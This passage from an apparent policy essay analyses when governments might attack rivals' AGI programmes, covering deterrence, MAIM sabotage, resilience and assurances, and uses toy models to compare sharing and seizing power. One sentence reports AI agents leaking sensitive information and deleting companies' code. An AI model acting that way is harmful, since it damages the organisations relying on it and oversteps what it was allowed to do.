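A rival that fears decline still needs a way to seize power that is likely to work and worth the consequences. Many analysts who expect competition over AGI to frighten governments doubt that one exists, or think other states can deter anyone from trying.

### What an attacker has to believe

Burdette and Demelash examined what would push a government to attack a rival's AI programme. In *Import AI 430*, an AI research newsletter, Clark (2025) quotes their four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting.

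A simple inequality shows how such variables combine. Let *w* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, *h* the chance that it would then exploit that lead, and *L* the loss that the other side would suffer. Let *e* be the chance that an attack would prevent all this, and *k* the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. An attack is worthwhile only if

*e* × *w* × *h* × *L* > *k*.

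Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it, and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war in which it would lose 200, so *k* is 20. If the government puts each of the three chances at one half, attacking has only a one-in-eight chance of preventing domination. The expected benefit of attacking is then 12.5, which is less than *k*, so the government holds back.

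This helps explain why Burdette and Demelash, after working through three scenarios, consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can use it in the attack, while a state that is behind has to guess what AGI can do and faces a stronger opponent. The table gives illustrative figures.

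| Attacker | *e* | *w* | *h* | *L* | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard trying to prevent a monopoly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Monopolist that fears domination if its rival catches up | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 36 |
| Monopolist that fears only the loss of its lead | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50 | 18 |

At a cost of 20, the monopolist attacks only if it fears domination. A monopolist that could accept parity has much less reason to attack, so the finding depends on what the leader expects to happen if it loses its lead.

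The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main finding as the earlier one but refers to preventive "attacks" rather than preventive "war". The change matters because a state can sabotage a data centre without starting a war, so even if war is unlikely, smaller attacks could be much more likely.

In the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, countries that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to panic. Clark sees a dilemma here, because officials who learn how powerful AI may become could become more willing to attack. But many will remain unsure, and RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia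 artificial general* notes that this uncertainty could either increase the pressure to act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

### Why AGI may not end nuclear deterrence

A government would have most reason to attack if its rival's AGI could destroy or conquer it. Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons would prevent either outcome. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to threaten the enemy's population. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea's economy is tiny and its population is 7 per cent of the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Similarly, AGI could make a country vastly richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

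Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake, as a state fighting for its survival usually does.

AGI could change this only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or by stopping almost every weapon from arriving. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. If each worked 99.99 per cent of the time, at least one would still fail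 about one time in ten. Backups would improve these odds, but the attacker could not test its estimate of them.

The defender can also respond by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, and choosing between plans by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Better missile defences would encourage it to deliver its weapons by other means. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon's argument rests mostly on missing information, the impossibility of testing, and the time it takes to build and deploy new weapons, so rapid gains in AI's reasoning do not refute it. The argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, though Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most urgent problems.

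Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that, because armies adapt to each other, even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories in war. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to race in secret or attack first.

If Fearon is right, the leaders of a nuclear power don't need to fear conquest by a rival with AGI, which removes the strongest motive for a preventive war but leaves others. Fearon expects AGI to help armies fight non-nuclear states, and perhaps to take marginal territory from nuclear ones. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also don't protect a company that is losing its market, or politicians who fear a coup by whoever controls their own country's AI.

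Fearon worries less about great-power war than about terrorists who use AGI to make biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies. The United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, as the superpowers once did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Attacks based on false beliefs

A government that wrongly believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right. In another chapter of the collection, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI therefore matter more for stability than how soon it arrives. Fearon partly agrees, and considers a planned surprise attack unlikely, but says that in a severe crisis two nuclear powers could each come to fear that the other would strike first. Rendall and colleagues also warn about unjustified fears.

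Fearon thinks that a government unsure whether a rival has secretly penetrated its systems will hesitate to begin any complicated military operation. Rendall and colleagues worry about a government that enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its forces. Both could be right, since the possibility of a hidden cyberattack restrains only governments that consider it.

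Some analysts already discuss open attacks. In August 2026 CNAS, a research organisation in Washington, published a report by Jacob Stokes on rivalry with China over AGI (CNAS 2026). Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China had finished it. Stokes added that American agencies would have to consider whether such strikes could lead to a general war.

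Mueller nevertheless expects deterrence to work about as well as it usually does. States are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, particularly since 1945. An AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force and they then decided that using it would benefit them. Chinese leaders may not have such a reason. They could let American companies do the pioneering work, then copy the results through espionage and try to put them to better use, which they couldn't do if they had wrecked the American laboratories.

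Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter than attacks that can't be hidden, such as bombing American data centres, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Attacks that are easy to hide usually do less damage, which limits what the attacker can gain. But a government could still misjudge the risk of exposure and start a conflict it had hoped to avoid.

Mueller recommends removing obvious weaknesses, getting better at identifying attackers, and talking to China about shared risks. The leading state should also avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. The US government has limited influence over such claims, because companies seeking investment have good reason to promise dramatic results.

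### A standing threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes this proposal, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Every state would know this in advance, so none would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to unrestricted development, a voluntary halt that nobody enforces, or a government project that seeks a monopoly.

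MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but its threat of sabotage should be easier to believe. Sabotage would come before a rival had won and could stop it from winning. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and cannot undo it, so a victim may gain nothing by retaliating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss deterrence through the threat of sabotage in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Its supporters think sabotage would cost a state much less than trying to win the race and would be less likely to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence worth further study, partly because it could halt progress, perhaps only temporarily, at whatever level AI had reached. It would also avoid the dangers of a race.

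Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examines the argument premise by premise in the institute's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The first is that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Delaney also questions the assumption that each country acts as a single decision-maker. This is roughly true of China, but in the United States many private companies make the key decisions about AI. He thinks the assumption may still be good enough, because Washington would probably take more control if China began sabotaging American projects. In any case, Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, to American state power.

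For MAIM to work, a state must expect to suffer badly if its rival succeeds, detect the rival's project in time, be able to disable it, and convince the rival that it would do so. The rival must then stop instead of hitting back. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

It is hard to convince a rival that a threat is serious without saying exactly what would trigger an attack. But Mueller points out that a precise red line lets the rival go right up to it safely, while a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. American and Russian leaders have also failed to carry out many such threats in the past decade. A red line for AI would be particularly hard to draw, because progress can come from better algorithms that outsiders cannot see.

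The two sides may not both want the stalemate, either. Mueller, citing the commentary by Rehman and colleagues, compares a state losing the race to a chess player willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the laggard 20 per cent. If each wrecks the other's project and they start again level, the laggard's chance rises to 50 per cent. The laggard would gain by starting this exchange even if the leader had never tried to dominate anyone.

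MAIM also requires both countries to remain vulnerable. Nuclear powers are vulnerable mainly because physics makes missiles hard to stop. But states could choose to protect their AI projects, and they have other reasons to do so, such as keeping out thieves and terrorists. Mueller doubts the United States could easily leave its AI industry exposed on purpose, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and is mostly privately owned.

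For MAIM to be effective, sabotage has to be likely to work (a high *e* in the inequality above) and have few downsides for the saboteur (a low *k*). Those conditions also give a frightened state the most reason to attack a rival that has done nothing aggressive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr finds MAIM compelling but does not want a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce limits on AI.

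If MAIM worked, it would weaken the motive to race for dominance, because no racer could expect to achieve it. It would not remove the fear of decline, which makes the threat believable. It could also increase the fear of a first strike, since each side would have to be ready at all times to attack the other's AI.

### Making second place safer

Frelinger and Mueller would instead reduce what an attack, or a rival's lead, could achieve. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produced. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to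 slow it down.

Clark reports a similar remedy in Burdette and Demelash's later version. If AGI depends on enormous computing centres, developers could spread their work across several fortified sites, so that losing a few would not stop it. This weakens the motive for a preventive attack by making it less likely to succeed. For the monopolist that fears domination, halving *e* from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the value of attacking from 36 to 18, which is less than the cost.

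Defences against a rival's new weapons reduce how much a state would lose by coming second, and so weaken its own reasons to race or strike. But they may not calm the rival. If it saw that it could not stop the American project once it was well protected, it might attack while the United States was still building the defences.

Protection is also expensive, and Mueller notes that a country has to pay for most of it in advance. An attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Some attacks on AI would cost so little that they could be worthwhile even with a small chance of success. Companies may also resist measures that slow their work unless they are convinced of the danger.

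Another RAND researcher, Brian Jackson, thinks coming second might even be an advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) divides the competition between countries into five races: to develop AGI, to use AI in their economies, to use it in their armed forces, to dominate the world market for it, and to manage its dangers. He expects the benefits of winning the first race to arrive over years, and to be reduced by accidents, misuse and social disruption.

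Jackson expects such accidents to be routine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems, because nobody can foresee how small failures will interact. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act on their own, to such systems. Agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies that used AI said they had mature arrangements for governing agents.

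A country that handles accidents and disruption from AGI better could overtake one that started earlier. Suppose AGI produces benefits of 100 a year in each of two countries. The first loses 40 of this to accidents and disruption, while the second starts two years later but loses only 20. The second country starts 120 behind, gains 20 a year on the first, and draws level after six years. Resilience matters more if accidents are severe or spread easily between countries.

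This weakens the belief that whoever is first will stay ahead, and so weakens the motive to race. It applies to companies as well as states, though a company may run out of money before it benefits from waiting. But the argument assumes that the first country cannot stop the second from catching up, so the prospect of doing better in the long run will not reassure a government that expects AGI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage.

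### Promising not to dominate

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM. Restraint would reduce the pressure to race, and assurance would reduce fear of a rival's intentions. Both depend on promises, so the commitment problem remains. Resilience doesn't require trust, so it is a useful safeguard if the promises fail.

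Mueller argues that deterrence should include reassurance because a government deciding whether to attack compares war with what it expects from peace. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders were desperate, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. Joint AI projects or more openness about American plans could make peace look better. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave, and when neither side would gain much by ending the arrangement. However, a bad reputation changes slowly, and foreign governments tend to trust a state's actions more than its statements.

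The leading country could also offer assurances on its own. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. This restraint would not require the United States to stop developing AI. There is some precedent, since at times during the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

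A public promise is the simplest option. Voters may punish a government that breaks one, and other countries may distrust it. But, as in Kydd's model, a greedy government would make the same promise if it expected to gain more by breaking it later. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for betraying a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit, and after a decisive victory other countries might be unable to punish the winner.

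Even an honest promise may not last, because leaders and their intentions can change. Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to limit what a future American government could do. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, use hardware that prevents models from having certain abilities, or tighten the rules on who may use the models and who may start a war. The strongest measures, which they call "foreclosure guarantees", would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy another country's independence. Some of these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

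The United States may not have to reassure a rival completely. Suppose *L* is 100 and *k* is 20, and the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive lead but has an 80 per cent chance of preventing this by force. The rival will attack if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that the United States would exploit the lead. If it thinks the lead has only an even chance of appearing, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If its attack also has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to work, so it reduces how much reassurance the United States has to give. The promise may not have to be permanent either, since, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

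Assurances of this kind reduce fear of a rival's intentions, which weakens the motives for preventive and preemptive attack. They do little to reduce the leader's temptation to dominate unless they remove its ability to do so. Limits on who may use the most powerful systems could also protect Americans from their own government, but a president who wanted to stay in power would have good reason to choose who enforces those limits.

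## Which conditions favour sharing and which favour seizing

Constitutional economists and theorists of preventive war could accept each other's reasoning and still give a government opposite advice. Whether it should share or seize power depends on how likely a seizure is to succeed, how much it would destroy, how far the government can trust its rival's promises, and how much it fears ending up with nothing. One example can combine all four factors, though its figures are illustrative and not estimates for any real contest.

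### A prize of 100

Two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it. Each values any amount at its square root, which economists often use to represent dislike of risk. The whole prize is therefore worth 10 and half of it is worth 7.07. Because the second 50 adds only 2.93, each rival would prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of winning everything.

If both wait and let the contest run, each has an even chance of 10 and an even chance of nothing, which is worth 5. A secure agreement to split the prize equally is worth 7.07. A costless seizure that succeeds with probability *s* is worth 10*s*, because a failed attempt leaves nothing. Seizing beats secure sharing only if

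10*s* > 7.07, which means *s* > 0.71.

Seizing is better than waiting whenever *s*, the chance of success, is above one half. A government with a 60 per cent chance of seizing the prize should therefore take a secure deal if it can get one, and seize if it cannot.

Now suppose the rules hold with probability 0.4, and the winner takes everything if they fail. Sharing is then worth

0.4 × 7.07 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.83,

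and the threshold for seizing falls to 0.58. Every ten percentage points of reliability raise the threshold by about two points, from 0.50 for a treaty that is sure to fail to 0.71 for one that is sure to hold.

If seizing destroys a fifth of the prize, the winner gets only 80, worth 8.94, and all the thresholds rise.

| Alternative to seizing | Threshold if seizing destroys nothing | Threshold if seizing destroys a fifth |
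|---|---|---|
| Secure equal split | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Equal split under rules that hold with probability 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Waiting | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With these numbers, doubt about whether the rules will hold matters more than the damage from fighting. A seizure would have to destroy about a third of the prize to offset the difference between a secure treaty and one with a 0.4 chance of holding.

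Even an unreliable treaty is better than waiting here, because a side that signs loses nothing if the rules fail. But signing would weaken a side if it slowed its programme as agreed and its rival did not. If this reduced its chance of winning after a breach to 30 per cent, sharing would be worth 4.63, and the side would do better to wait.

The rules also don't have to divide the prize equally. If they guarantee the loser 20 and leave the winner 80, each side's expected utility is 6.71, which is more than four fifths of the way from the utility of waiting to that of an equal split. Rivals who could never agree on equal shares might still agree on a minimum for whoever loses.

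### Fear, secrecy and shared disaster

Suppose the split is secure as long as nobody attacks, and whichever side moves first has a 60 per cent chance of seizing the prize. Sharing is then worth 7.07 and seizing 6, so both sides prefer to share. But if there is a chance *q* that the rival will seize first and leave nothing, sharing is worth 7.07 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 6 once *q* exceeds about 15 per cent. As in the stag hunt, two rivals who both prefer sharing can still end up seizing because each fears the other will.

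Protecting the victim makes these rivals much less likely to seize power out of fear of being attacked. If a side that kept the rules would always retain 20, a successful seizure would bring only 80, and sharing would remain the better choice until the chance of being attacked reached about 66 per cent. This works only if the attacker is not protected too. If a side whose seizure failed could also keep 20, an attempt would be worth 7.16, slightly more than the secure split, and each side would seize even if it fully trusted the other. Unlike a fortified data centre, which protects its owner whatever the owner has done, a treaty can withdraw its guarantees from an aggressor.

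An attacker may also escape the consequences of failure by hiding the attempt. If failed sabotage always went unnoticed, the saboteur would keep its half of the prize, so an attempt that required no resources would be worth making however small its chance of success. If the saboteur would lose everything when discovered, an operation with a 30 per cent chance of success would be better than a secure split only if the chance of discovery after a failure was below about 18 per cent. Good detection can therefore protect a deal even when it cannot prevent the sabotage from working.

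Racing to seize power also risks an accident that ruins both sides, which favours sharing only if sharing makes the accident less likely. Roussel and colleagues put a winning racer's chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent. If a seizure carries that risk, and catastrophe and defeat are both worth nothing, the racer must have more than an 83 per cent chance of winning, provided it avoids catastrophe, for racing to beat a safe and secure split. But if the ordinary contest is just as dangerous, seizing still beats waiting at any chance above one half. As Tan points out, a danger present in both choices does not affect which is better.

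Governments may disagree about how great the danger is. Rendall and colleagues expect even people who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe. They also think that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. When one government sees a strong case for restraint, another may therefore think its rival is trying to slow it down.

Even odds make a deal attractive, but they can also make seizing power look feasible. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most tempted to sprint by cutting corners when they are close to level. In the example, cutting corners might raise a rival's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. That would be enough to make the rival abandon rules with a 0.4 chance of holding, but not a secure split.

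### Rivals who do not mind risk

If the rivals cared only about their expected winnings, waiting and an equal split would both be worth 50 to each of them. They would gain nothing by sharing, and either would try to seize the prize if its chance of success were even slightly above one half. Such rivals have a reason to share only if the contest would waste part of the prize. If arming and accidents would use up 20, for example, waiting would be worth 40 to each rival and a secure equal split would be worth 50.

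That waste can also favour a quick seizure. If the rules hold with probability 0.4, sharing is worth 44 to these rivals, so a seizure that wastes nothing beats it with only a 44 per cent chance of success. A government might then accept worse odds today to avoid years of wasteful competition.

A government that dislikes risk finds sharing more attractive, but its caution does not make it prefer waiting to seizing. Both are gambles in which the loser gets nothing, so if seizing destroys none of the prize, any government, cautious or bold, should prefer to seize whenever *s* is above one half. If seizing destroys a fifth of the prize, the cautious government is readier to seize. Its threshold is 0.56, compared with 0.63 for a government indifferent to risk, because it cares more about avoiding ending up with nothing than about how much it wins. Caution therefore helps to keep the peace only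 where a deal has some chance of holding.

Some leaders may enjoy risk. If a leader valued amounts at their square, the whole prize would be worth four times as much as half of it. An even chance of winning everything would then be twice as good as a secure half, so the leader would not be satisfied with an equal split. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which risk-averse groups arm less than risk-neutral ones and, when resources are unequal enough, risk-seeking groups are less likely to keep the peace. The paper suggests that this could explain why armed groups and coup plotters in the Sahel attack much stronger opponents, but the model doesn't show that these groups are risk-seeking. A weak group might also attack because it expects to be destroyed if it waits.

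### Insuring against defeat or making it less likely

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker described two ways to prepare for a loss besides buying insurance. "Self-insurance" makes the loss smaller, and "self-protection" makes it less likely. Fire-resistant walls are self-insurance against fire, and a burglar alarm is self-protection against theft.

A treaty that guarantees something to the loser resembles insurance, because it limits what the loser suffers. Seizing power is a form of self-protection, which makes defeat less likely but no less harmful if it happens.

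States must rely on their own efforts more than householders do because they usually cannot buy insurance for a whole country. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, illustrate states' choices with an island that can insure itself against floods by storing food and protect itself by building dikes. Without dikes, the island floods every other year and must store all the food it needs for a flood in the single dry year before it. With 15-foot dikes, it floods only once in eleven years and can store a tenth of that food in each dry year, so protection makes self-insurance easier. If the officials in charge of food and those in charge of dikes ignore each other's work, the island may spend everything on stockpiles and nothing on preventing floods. The published version of the paper, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, attributes this problem to the way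 bureaucracies manage security.

Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments pay far too little attention to measures that make war and other disasters less likely. This self-protection includes diplomacy and foreign aid and is not mainly military. Like dikes, diplomacy and aid can make one country safer without endangering another. Seizure, by contrast, protects one side by making the other side's defeat more likely, so two rivals cannot both have a 70 per cent chance of winning the same prize. If both try to seize it, their efforts may cancel out and leave each with an even chance of winning what remains. If a fifth of the prize is gone, that chance is worth 4.47 to each, less than if neither had tried.

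Higher stakes increase the demand for both insurance and protection. Suppose a secure treaty requires 3 units of effort from each side, measured on the same scale as the square roots, and a seizure with a 70 per cent chance of success also requires 3.

| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 5 | 10 |
| Treaty | 4.07 | 11.14 |
| Seizure | 4 | 11 |

When the prize is 100, neither the treaty nor the seizure is better than waiting. When it is 400, both are better than waiting, and a small change in the odds would determine which is best. So even if AGI raises the stakes, that alone is not a reason to prefer either a treaty or a race. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that wanting to prevent an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which motivates supporters of racing, is an equally good reason to cooperate.

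Doubt about whether AGI will bring a lasting advantage weakens the case for both the treaty and the seizure, since each takes the same effort whether or not the prize is real. With a prize of 400, the treaty is worth the effort only if the chance that the prize is real exceeds 72 per cent, and the seizure only if it exceeds 75 per cent. Tan recounts that in ordinary technology races, enough uncertainty can lead rival firms to hold back together until the prospects are clearer. Tan doubts that this would happen with AGI, because a state that came second could lose its sovereignty, whereas a firm risks only its investment.

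### When a treaty discourages arming

Insurance can weaken the motive for self-protection because it narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes, according to Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. In the example, a reliable guarantee that the loser keeps 20 more than halves the reward for getting ahead. A side that raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points gains only 0.45 with the guarantee, compared with 1 if the winner takes everything.

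Insurance and self-protection can also reinforce each other. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) summarises Ehrlich and Becker's finding that people sometimes put less effort into preventing a loss when insurance becomes more expensive. This can happen if insurers charge careful customers less, because people who buy more cover then gain more from being careful.

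A treaty that gives the stronger side a larger share similarly gives rivals a reason to arm before negotiations. A side that raised its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent would get 60 per cent of the prize instead of 50. Fixing the shares at one half would remove that reason, but it might not satisfy a favourite. If one side has a 70 per cent chance of winning, waiting is worth 7 to it and half the prize is worth 7.07. It would sign, but it would seize the prize instead if doing so could raise its chance of winning by even one or two points. If its share were 70 per cent, it would need at least an 84 per cent chance of winning before seizing was worthwhile. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between rewarding strength and leaving the stronger side dissatisfied.

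People who most dread a loss may spend less than others to prevent it, as the economists Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985. Suppose someone with 200 has a 65 per cent chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35 per cent. The payment reduces the average loss by 30. But a person whose utility is the square root of their wealth should refuse, because if the loss happens anyway, the payment leaves them with 70 instead of 100.

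A government that spends its reserves on a war to seize power and loses may be worse off than one that merely fell behind. Bruno Jullien and colleagues found in 1999 that greater dislike of risk increases spending on protection only if the chance of loss is already small enough. Fear of ruin is therefore a better reason to attempt a seizure that is likely to succeed than one that will probably fail.

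### When a fair share looks like a loss

So far, each rival has judged an outcome by how much it would end up with. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend instead to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. In a 1979 experiment, they asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Four fifths took the sure 3,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average.

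With political insurance, a government accepts a guaranteed, moderate outcome instead of a gamble. Two equal rivals who have not yet won anything may see half the prize as a gain and accept it, but a leader that now holds 80 per cent of the world's advanced computing power may see the same half as a loss and gamble to avoid it.

The example can show how much this matters if a gain is valued at its square root and a loss at minus twice the square root of its size. The factor of two reflects Kahneman and Tversky's later work, which suggests that losses weigh roughly twice as heavily as equal gains. The options are still a secure half of the prize or a seizure that yields the whole prize if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

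| Reference point | How a secure half looks | Seizing beats it if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gain of 50 | 0.71 |
| 50 | Neither a gain nor a loss | 0.67 |
| 80 | A loss of 30 | 0.31 |
| 100 | A loss of 50 | 0.29 |

A government that measures gains and losses from 80 would thus attempt a seizure that was more likely to fail than succeed. It gambles because each further loss hurts less than the one before. Losing all 80 is only about 1.6 times as bad for it as losing 30, so once it expects to lose 30 it is willing to risk the rest. The extra weight it puts on losses raises its threshold, which would be only 0.26 if losses counted no more than gains.

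A leader can also gamble by waiting. Suppose waiting gives it an even chance of keeping its 80 and an even chance of falling to 20. It would prefer that to a sure 50, although the average is the same, and it would attack only if its chance of success exceeded 45 per cent. A leader that still hopes to avoid decline may therefore reject a treaty and do nothing. It becomes more likely to attack once it is sure it will fall behind.

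Leaders' willingness to share depends heavily on the reference point they use to judge gains and losses. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* adds Kahneman and Tversky's ideas to Fearon's bargaining model and shows that bargaining behaviour differs when the reference point is based on power, equal shares, the status quo or a demand for everything. In an open contest, two governments that each believed they were winning could both regard half the prize as a loss, even if an outsider thought their odds were equal. Concessions also become harder to trade, because giving something up hurts one government twice as much as gaining the same amount pleases its rival.

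Some evidence suggests that policymakers care more about losses than gains. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 disputes that the United States began under Section 301, a law it uses to challenge other countries' trade practices. American officials were more resolute when trying to avoid losses than when seeking gains. But resolve in a trade dispute differs from willingness to gamble, and none of these disputes put the country's survival at risk.

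Levy has examined how far Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory applies to states. Many experiments let people choose between a gamble and a sure thing, but foreign policy rarely offers a risk-free option, according to Wikisum's *Prospect theory, rational choice, and international relations*, a set of notes on Levy's 1997 article. Researchers had also tested the theory on individuals rather than groups. In a group such as a cabinet, members may check a reckless leader, or they may all come to see decline as a loss. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect declining leaders to take greater risks than the simple arithmetic would justify, but it can't be used to predict which of them will.

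### The conditions compared

Each condition matters most under one or more of the four kinds of uncertainty about future rank: an open contest, an expected decline, doubt about whether power will shift, and doubt about a rival's intentions. Some conditions, such as patience, can favour sharing in some situations and seizing in others.

| Condition | Direction | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
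| The rules are likely to hold | Sharing | Open contest, expected decline |
| The two sides are evenly matched | Sharing if the rules are reliable, otherwise seizing | Open contest |
| Leaders dread ending up with nothing | Sharing, but only if the rules have some chance of holding | Open contest |
| The loser is sure to keep something | Sharing, if a failed attacker loses that protection | Open contest, doubt about intentions |
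| The stakes are higher | Sharing or seizing rather than waiting | Open contest, expected decline |
| The contest itself is wasteful | Sharing or seizing rather than waiting | Open contest |
| Haste could cause a disaster that restraint would prevent | Sharing | Open contest, doubt about whether power will shift |
| A seizure would probably succeed | Seizing | All four |
| A seizure would destroy much of the prize | Sharing or waiting | All four |
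| Failed attempts are hard to detect | Seizing | Doubt about intentions |
| The rival may seize first | Seizing | Doubt about intentions |
| Decline will be fast, large and certain | Seizing | Expected decline |
| Leaders see decline as a loss | Seizing if decline looks certain, waiting if they can still hope to avoid it | Expected decline, doubt about whether power will shift |
| AGI may not bring a lasting advantage | Waiting | Doubt about whether power will shift |
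| Leaders are patient | Sharing in an open contest, seizing in decline | Open contest, expected decline |

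## Whether insecure governments bind themselves or entrench themselves

A government that expects a close election can strengthen the courts so that they will protect it if it loses, which is a form of political insurance. It can also turn the courts against its opponents so that it never has to leave office, which is a form of seizure. Elections are frequent and courts keep records, so political scientists can check which choice insecure governments tend to make.

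### Evidence that insecure politicians want stronger courts

To test the insurance theory, Ginsburg compared eighteen countries that had set up constitutional courts after communism collapsed. He measured each leading party's dominance by the gap between its share of seats and the runner-up's, usually in the first election under the new constitution. If the theory is right, a party confident of governing will want a small court with short terms for judges and little access for the public.

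Court size fitted this prediction best. Courts had about one fewer judge for every additional ten percentage points in the leading party's advantage. They averaged 13.5 judges in the eight countries where that advantage was below 20 points, compared with 9.6 in the other ten. Judges' terms were also somewhat shorter and access to the court somewhat narrower where one party dominated, but those patterns could easily be due to chance.

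Eighteen countries is a small sample, and a large court is not necessarily independent, since governments sometimes add judges to control a court. The seat gap also measures an election's result, which may differ from what the constitution's drafters expected. Ginsburg's history of France helps with this last problem. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of winning elections, created a constitutional council that only a few officeholders could petition, and only before a law took effect. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party led a coalition, let minority groups in parliament petition it too.

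A much larger study covers 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, with more than 2,200 observations, each for one country in one year. Its researchers objected that earlier tests had considered only the chance of losing office and ignored how bad losing would be. They measured how bad it would be by the share of a country's post-war leaders who had suffered prison, exile or a violent death after leaving office. In 1970 this share was over 60 per cent in Venezuela, 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and zero in India.

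They then calculated the demand for insurance as

competition × (1 + share of former leaders punished).

Competition runs from 0, when the opposition has no seats, to 1, when a single opposition party holds them all. Demand for insurance equals competition × (1 + the share of former leaders punished). If two countries both score 0.4 on competition, but one has punished all its former leaders and the other none, demand is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Without the added 1, demand would be zero in any country that had never punished a leader.

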